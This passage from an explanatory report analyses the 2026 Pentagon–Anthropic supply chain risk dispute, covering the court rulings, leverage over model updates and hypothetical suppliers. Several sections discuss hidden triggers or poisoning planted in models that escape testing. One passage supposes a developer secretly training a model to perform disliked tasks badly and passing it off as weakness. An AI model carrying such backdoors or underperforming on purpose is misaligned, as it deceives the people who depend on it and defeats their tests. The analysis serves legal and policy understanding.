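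OpenAI may have had more leverage than Anthropic in the week after the exclusion because the Pentagon needed a replacement for Claude. Within days, the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's additional wording on purchased data about Americans. Scientific American attributes this change instead to a backlash against the deal inside and outside OpenAI. But the timing suggests that a developer can ask for more before it delivers a model than afterwards, when the agency already has a working copy.

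The dispute doesn't fully test the leverage argument, because the Pentagon ended the relationship and Anthropic didn't withhold anything. But it shows that a government may accept months of disruption to avoid a supplier's conditions. It also made that leverage harder for other developers to get. Michael told reporters in September that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, and that the "number one idea is to get multiple models". If a developer now refuses to supply an update, the Pentagon can turn to other suppliers, unless the new model can do something important that theirs can't.

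### The F-35 and its manufacturer

The Pentagon has depended on suppliers for much longer in weapons maintenance. The best-known case is the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin builds. The company also manages much of the plane's upkeep, and the military has lacked some of the technical data it needs to do more of that work itself.

*F-35 Aircraft*, a September 2023 report by the Government Accountability Office, found that only about 55% of the aircraft were mission capable in March 2023, meaning able to fly and perform at least one of their missions. The goals were 85% to 90%, depending on the model. More than 10,000 parts were waiting for repair, partly because the military was behind schedule in setting up its own repair depots. The auditors recommended that the Pentagon reassess how to divide the work between the government and contractors.

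The F-35 also shows how a customer can depend on a supplier for upgrades. In *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (September 2025), the same auditors reported that Lockheed delivered 110 aircraft in 2024, all late, by an average of 238 days. Delays to a package of new hardware and software were a major cause. The Pentagon refused upgraded aircraft for a year, then began accepting them before the software was ready for combat. It also kept paying incentive fees for late deliveries. It had no other source of F-35s, so it accepted performance that a customer with a choice might have rejected.

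A frontier developer has some of the same advantages. An agency that has a model's weights but not its training data is like an air force that has a plane but not the data to repair it. Both can use what they have, but they need the supplier for the next improvement.

However, a model depends less on its developer than an aircraft does on its supplier, and this difference matters most for leverage. An aircraft needs parts and repairs to keep flying, so its owner soon feels the loss of a supplier. A model needs working computers and people to run them, but it needs nothing more from its developer. Models are also easier to replace. The owner of a fleet of F-35s can't switch to another company's fighter in eight months, while rival language models all accept ordinary text and can often run on similar chips.

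Lockheed's position also gave it money and patience from its customer, but no say in how the military uses the aircraft. Lockheed has little reason to ask for that say, since it earns most of its revenue from the US government. Anthropic had enough other customers to risk asking, but the Pentagon could refuse because it had other developers to turn to.

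## Whether a developer's remaining control is a security risk to the state

In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic's influence over Claude a danger to national security, although it tolerates its own dependence on Lockheed Martin. Anthropic was the first American company to receive a supply chain risk designation, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). The designation is a formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems, and it lets an agency exclude the supplier's products.

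The government's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anthropic shapes how Claude behaves.
2. Anthropic insists on limits that the Pentagon rejects.
3. Anthropic could therefore change Claude, or withhold it, to enforce those limits.
4. A military system that relies on Claude could then fail when troops need it.
5. Claude therefore endangers military systems, and the Pentagon may exclude it.

Anthropic accepts that it shapes Claude, since every developer shapes its models through training, and it openly insisted on its two bans. The dispute is mostly about the word "could" in the third step. The word may mean only that Anthropic is able to do these things, or that there is some real chance it would.

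Suppose a supplier plants a hidden change in a new model with probability p, and the Pentagon's tests miss such a change with probability m. The chance that a sabotaged model goes into use is p × m. If the Pentagon switches to another supplier, whose probability is q, and tests its models equally well, it lowers that chance by

(p − q) × m

If p and q are equal, the switch gains nothing, however poor the tests are. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the government conceded that Claude is no riskier as a technology than any other "black box" AI model. Its case there therefore depended on p being larger for Anthropic than for other developers, and its only reason for thinking so was that it no longer trusted the company.

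### The two designations and Michael's memorandum

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws on March 3. The older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from when Congress feared that a globalized technology industry had exposed the military to attacks through its suppliers. It covers national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or commanding troops. The other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. An early analysis in Lawfare found only one earlier publicly reported use of these powers, in September 2025.

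Hegseth had gone further than either law in a social media post on February 27. He ordered every company that does business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including activity unrelated to defense. The government later conceded that no statute authorized the order and did not defend it.

Emil Michael wrote the four-page memorandum that justified the designations. It is dated March 2, one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behavior during a military operation. He also warned that Claude might "drift", or get worse as Anthropic gave it new data, and that new versions might contain hidden flaws. The warning about drift doesn't apply to a deployed copy, which is static.

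Michael then described how a contract negotiation had become a security threat. In his account, the risk grew as Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for an approval role in operations, and used the talks for publicity, and as its leadership questioned a use of Claude during active operations. None of these is an act of sabotage, but Michael argued that the restrictive terms alone met the legal definition of a supply chain risk because they gave Anthropic an "operational veto".

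### From remote shutdown to future versions

The danger that the government described changed as the cases went on.

| Date in 2026 | Where it appears | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| March 2 | Michael's memorandum | Anthropic disables or alters Claude during an operation; hidden flaws in new versions are a lesser concern |
| March 17 | Michael's first declaration in California | Anthropic shuts off or alters Claude before or during an operation |
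| March 24 | Michael's second declaration | Anthropic changes Claude through updates |
| By August | Government briefs in California | Anthropic secretly "poisons" a future version |
| September 25 | The D.C. Circuit's opinion | Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior, quite openly, whenever it trains a new version |

The government's fear of a remote shutdown didn't last, because it had no evidence that Anthropic could reach a deployed model. Its lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern". As the law firm Jones Walker pointed out, the D.C. Circuit had asked both sides in April whether Anthropic can affect its models "before or after" delivering them. Anthropic had a good answer about the period after delivery, but it couldn't deny that it affects a model before delivery, because that is when it makes the model.

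Secret poisoning is a more serious worry than the government's thin evidence might suggest. A developer that controls all of a model's training could hide a trigger in it, like the name that set off German answers in Clarke and colleagues' experiment, and testers who didn't know the trigger would probably miss it. But the government didn't use such research to show that its tests were inadequate. It also had an audit of its existing Anthropic technology under way, and didn't claim that the audit had found anything malicious.

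Open influence is a different kind of problem from a poisoned model, which fails without warning, perhaps in combat. If a supplier announces that its model may not be used for a certain task, the inconvenience may be serious, but officers know about it in advance. They can plan to use something else for that task and test whether the model refuses related tasks that they do need.

### The California ruling

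Judge Rita Lin decided the California case on August 27. Under § 3252, a supply chain risk is the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin read this as aimed at covert acts and hacks, and held that a position on contract terms that a company states openly has little to do with them. The government argued that Anthropic might turn to sabotage if it didn't get its way. Lin found nothing to support this, since the company had negotiated politely for months and offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

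She pointed out that many technology suppliers could slip an unwanted function into an update. Anthropic differed only in that it had asked questions and publicly explained why it refused the Pentagon's terms. If that were enough to make a company an adversary, the statutory definition would hardly limit the secretary.

Lin also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Hegseth attacked the company's "rhetoric" and "ideology" in his post, and Michael repeatedly cited Anthropic's public statements in his memorandum. Anthropic's usage limits had been in place for two years without any recorded concern about supply chain risk.

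To win on this point, the government had to show that it would have taken the same steps if Anthropic had refused the terms quietly. The government made this harder by arguing in one of its filings that Anthropic might secretly alter a model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". If so, signing the contract would not have removed the danger, and the refusal to sign can't fully explain the punishment.

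The procedure was also defective. Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating with the company. The law requires the secretary to tell Congress which milder measures the department considered, but Hegseth's letters didn't discuss any. Anthropic had no chance to respond beforehand, which Lin held violated due process. She thought this mattered because the company could easily have corrected the mistake about remote access.

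Lin ruled only partly for Anthropic. She rejected its claim that President Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The D.C. Circuit upheld the § 4713 designation on September 25 by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Bot Mutiny, a small news site, quotes the opinion at length in *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

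The majority's reasoning depends heavily on how it read two verbs in Section 4713, which covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. Neither meaning requires a bad motive. The judges said they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but the definition depends on what the company does, "not why Anthropic does it".

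Anthropic had argued that it can't control a delivered copy. The majority answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". So the customer's need for updates, which gives a developer some bargaining power, also became a reason to exclude the developer.

This answer is a strong reply to the claim that Anthropic has no influence, but it does less to show a danger, because the Pentagon tests every new version and can reject it. Any replacement for Claude would also come from a company that trains its own models. The main difference is that the other developers agreed to lawful use without Anthropic's bans, so Anthropic's refusal to drop them affects the outcome far more than the technology does.

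The majority also accepted that Hegseth had no reasonable milder option, since examining every use of Claude by every prime contractor would have been slow, expensive and uncertain, and that he was entitled to prefer "a clean break". The judges held that any error in the notice given to Anthropic was harmless. Anthropic received the supporting material on March 19 and responded to it, and Hegseth refused on June 3 to reconsider.

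### Why both rulings can stand

The two laws use similar language, but the differences matter a great deal for Anthropic.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Listed acts | Sabotage, maliciously introducing an unwanted function | The same, plus extracting data |
| Catch-all act | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
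| Target | A national security system | A product in the supply chain |
| Where a company can challenge it | Federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit |
| Outcome for Anthropic | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

The narrower definition covers an adversary who subverts a system, who is almost necessarily hostile, while the broader one covers any person who manipulates a product, including a friendly supplier. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. The government had also told the appeals court that the designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). Setting one aside therefore leaves the other in force.

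In practice, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work on them. The California ruling removed Hegseth's wider boycott, so a defense company can use Claude for unrelated business. The ruling also removed the ban on Anthropic's technology at most of the civilian agencies Anthropic had sued.

The findings on speech are harder to reconcile. Hegseth made both designations on the same day, and Michael's memorandum supplied most of the reasons for both. Lin concluded that the government was punishing speech. The D.C. Circuit agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected, but held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. In an April order, the judges had already described the refusal as "the impetus" for the designation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk"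 Designation* (2026) reproduces that order.

Neither court has authority over the other, so the findings can both stand legally. The findings may also concern slightly different speech. The appeals court referred to Anthropic's support for more regulation of AI, which Hegseth may not have cared much about. Lin was more concerned with Anthropic's public account of its quarrel with the Pentagon, an account that Hegseth and Michael both complained about. She also treated the posts by Trump and Hegseth, which contain the clearest signs of anger, as government actions in their own right.

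### Whether an open limit can be manipulation

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting in the D.C. Circuit, argued that the words around "manipulate" narrow its meaning. Because the list includes sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions, she read the catch-all as covering only "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". In her view, the law doesn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

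The text partly supports Henderson, because sabotage is hostile by nature. It also partly supports the majority, because Congress put "maliciously" before only one item in the list, and someone can extract data without malice. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe the threats it had in mind.

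In practice, the majority's reading covers too much ordinary software. Bitmanagement used license keys to tie its program to a single computer, so it was controlling how the program operated and declining to allow its use elsewhere. Under the two dictionary meanings, this might have made the company a supply chain risk. The secretary must still find that excluding a product is necessary for national security and that no milder measure is reasonably available. But courts defer heavily to such findings, so the definition was one of the firmer limits on the secretary's power to exclude products.

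CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, argues that the ruling turns a defense against foreign espionage into a way to put pressure on contractors. It objects that the majority treats transparent license terms as hostile acts. CCIA's members sell to the government and want to keep control of their terms, so they have a stake in the outcome. But others shared the concern. The D.C. Circuit's opinion lists 15 outside briefs for Anthropic, including ones from former military leaders and from employees of OpenAI and Google, and one for the government.

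Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed that one brief, makes the main opposing argument. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but argues that commanders face uncertainty if a supplier they depend on "reserves control over lawful military uses". On this view, no supplier should hold a veto over lawful operations, because even a well-intentioned one could leave a unit with software that won't do what the unit needs.

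This is a good argument against buying Claude. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, accepted this at the May hearing, saying that the government can choose not to buy a model that doesn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The argument is weaker as grounds for finding that Anthropic endangers national security. Anthropic's bans also gave the company no real veto.

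The government's best reply is that if the Pentagon stops buying Claude directly, a prime contractor might still build it into a product and sell that to the Pentagon. Lin answered that ordinary procurement rules seem able to deal with this, citing one that restricts large subcontracts with barred companies. But that rule covers only companies already barred, suspended or facing such action, and it exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, so it might not have kept Claude out. The Pentagon could instead have written the exclusion into its contracts one by one, which is roughly the work the D.C. Circuit said Hegseth could avoid.

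### The request for a rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, with either the same three judges or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic accuses the majority of giving the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without any evidence of hostility. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with earlier rulings and with Lin's. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's broader argument that American businesses now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

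The court does not seem to have ruled on the petition by early December. Morse expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. That is a small sample. Until the court acts, the § 4713 designation remains in force.

The California litigation may continue too. The government appealed Lin's March 26 temporary order to the Ninth Circuit, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Bot Mutiny cites a WIRED report that both disputes could involve years of appeals, so other developers may have to negotiate contracts without knowing which reading of the law will last.

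### The developer's dilemma

A developer that can switch off or alter a delivered model can act if it discovers that the model is dangerous. The customer may see the same power as a threat to its operations, as Michael did in his memorandum. If the developer gives up that power, it has only the customer's written promise and cannot check whether the customer keeps it.

Anthropic's experience suggests that a developer may still be treated as a security risk after giving up control of its model. Anthropic proved in California that it had almost no technical control over Claude Gov after delivery. The D.C. Circuit still upheld the company's exclusion, because it had kept two written limits and the ability to train the next model. A developer can't give up that ability and remain a developer, so to be safe under the majority's reading, it would probably have to give up the limits.

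Developers also have to describe their control to both the public and the government. OpenAI reassured the public by announcing that it controls its own safety stack. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, a classifier that blocks a prompt might count as manipulating a product to deny its function. This doesn't harm OpenAI while it and the Pentagon agree on what the classifier should block, but if they disagreed, the Pentagon could cite the announcement as evidence of a risk. Anthropic had the reverse problem, because the evidence that helped it in court also showed the public that it couldn't enforce its bans.

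The ruling may also make developers less candid. Anthropic told the Pentagon which uses it objected to, and the disagreement led to its exclusion. Another developer with the same objections might keep them out of the contract, train the model to do those tasks badly and call the result a technical weakness. This would be deceptive and would fit either statute much better than anything Anthropic is known to have done. But the Pentagon might never find out, and it would be worse off than with a supplier that stated its limits openly.

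### Three suppliers

Suppose three American companies each sell the Pentagon a model and openly ban its use for mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon rejects the ban.

The first company, Switch, can shut its model down remotely. It discloses this in the contract and promises to use the shutdown only after a serious breach. Switch is a security risk even if its managers are loyal, because an enemy that broke into the company's systems could shut down the model during a battle. The Pentagon would have good reason to reject this design or insist on holding the controls itself. The Pentagon might still have trouble designating Switch under Lin's reading of § 3252, since it would need some reason to expect hostile use. The designation would be easy to defend under the D.C. Circuit's reading of § 4713.

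The second company, Update, can't access a model after delivering it but trains each new version. Anthropic was in essentially this position. The Pentagon can test a new version, reject it and keep using the old one, so Update can't surprise it in the middle of an operation unless Update has hidden something the tests miss. Lin's reasoning would protect Update, but the D.C. Circuit's would not as long as Update insists on a limit the Pentagon considers unacceptable.

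The third company, Leave, hands over the weights and the software to run them, and then has no further dealings with the Pentagon. After that, its ban exists only in the license. Leave should be safe under Lin's reading and is probably safer than Update under the D.C. Circuit's, because it will never train another version for the Pentagon. Leave might not be entirely safe, since § 4713 also covers manipulation of a product's design. If Leave had trained its model to refuse surveillance tasks, the Pentagon could argue that this denies a function in every copy.

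| Supplier | Likely result under Lin's reading of § 3252 | Likely result under the D.C. Circuit's reading of § 4713 | Main danger to the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Uncertain | Risk | The company, or a thief, stops the model in use |
| Update | No risk | Risk | A new version contains something that tests miss |
| Leave | No risk | Uncertain | The delivered copy has a flaw, and nobody will fix it |

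Leave keeps the least control, but its model isn't necessarily the safest. If the company planted a hidden trigger before delivery, the trigger would work just as well after the company had gone. A trigger hidden in an open-weight model from a developer in a rival country would also keep working. That developer has no control over a downloaded copy, yet the Pentagon would have more reason to fear its model than one from a domestic company that trains every update and argues openly about its terms. To judge the danger, the Pentagon would have to ask who trained the model, what they might have wanted to hide and how well the Pentagon's own tests would find it.
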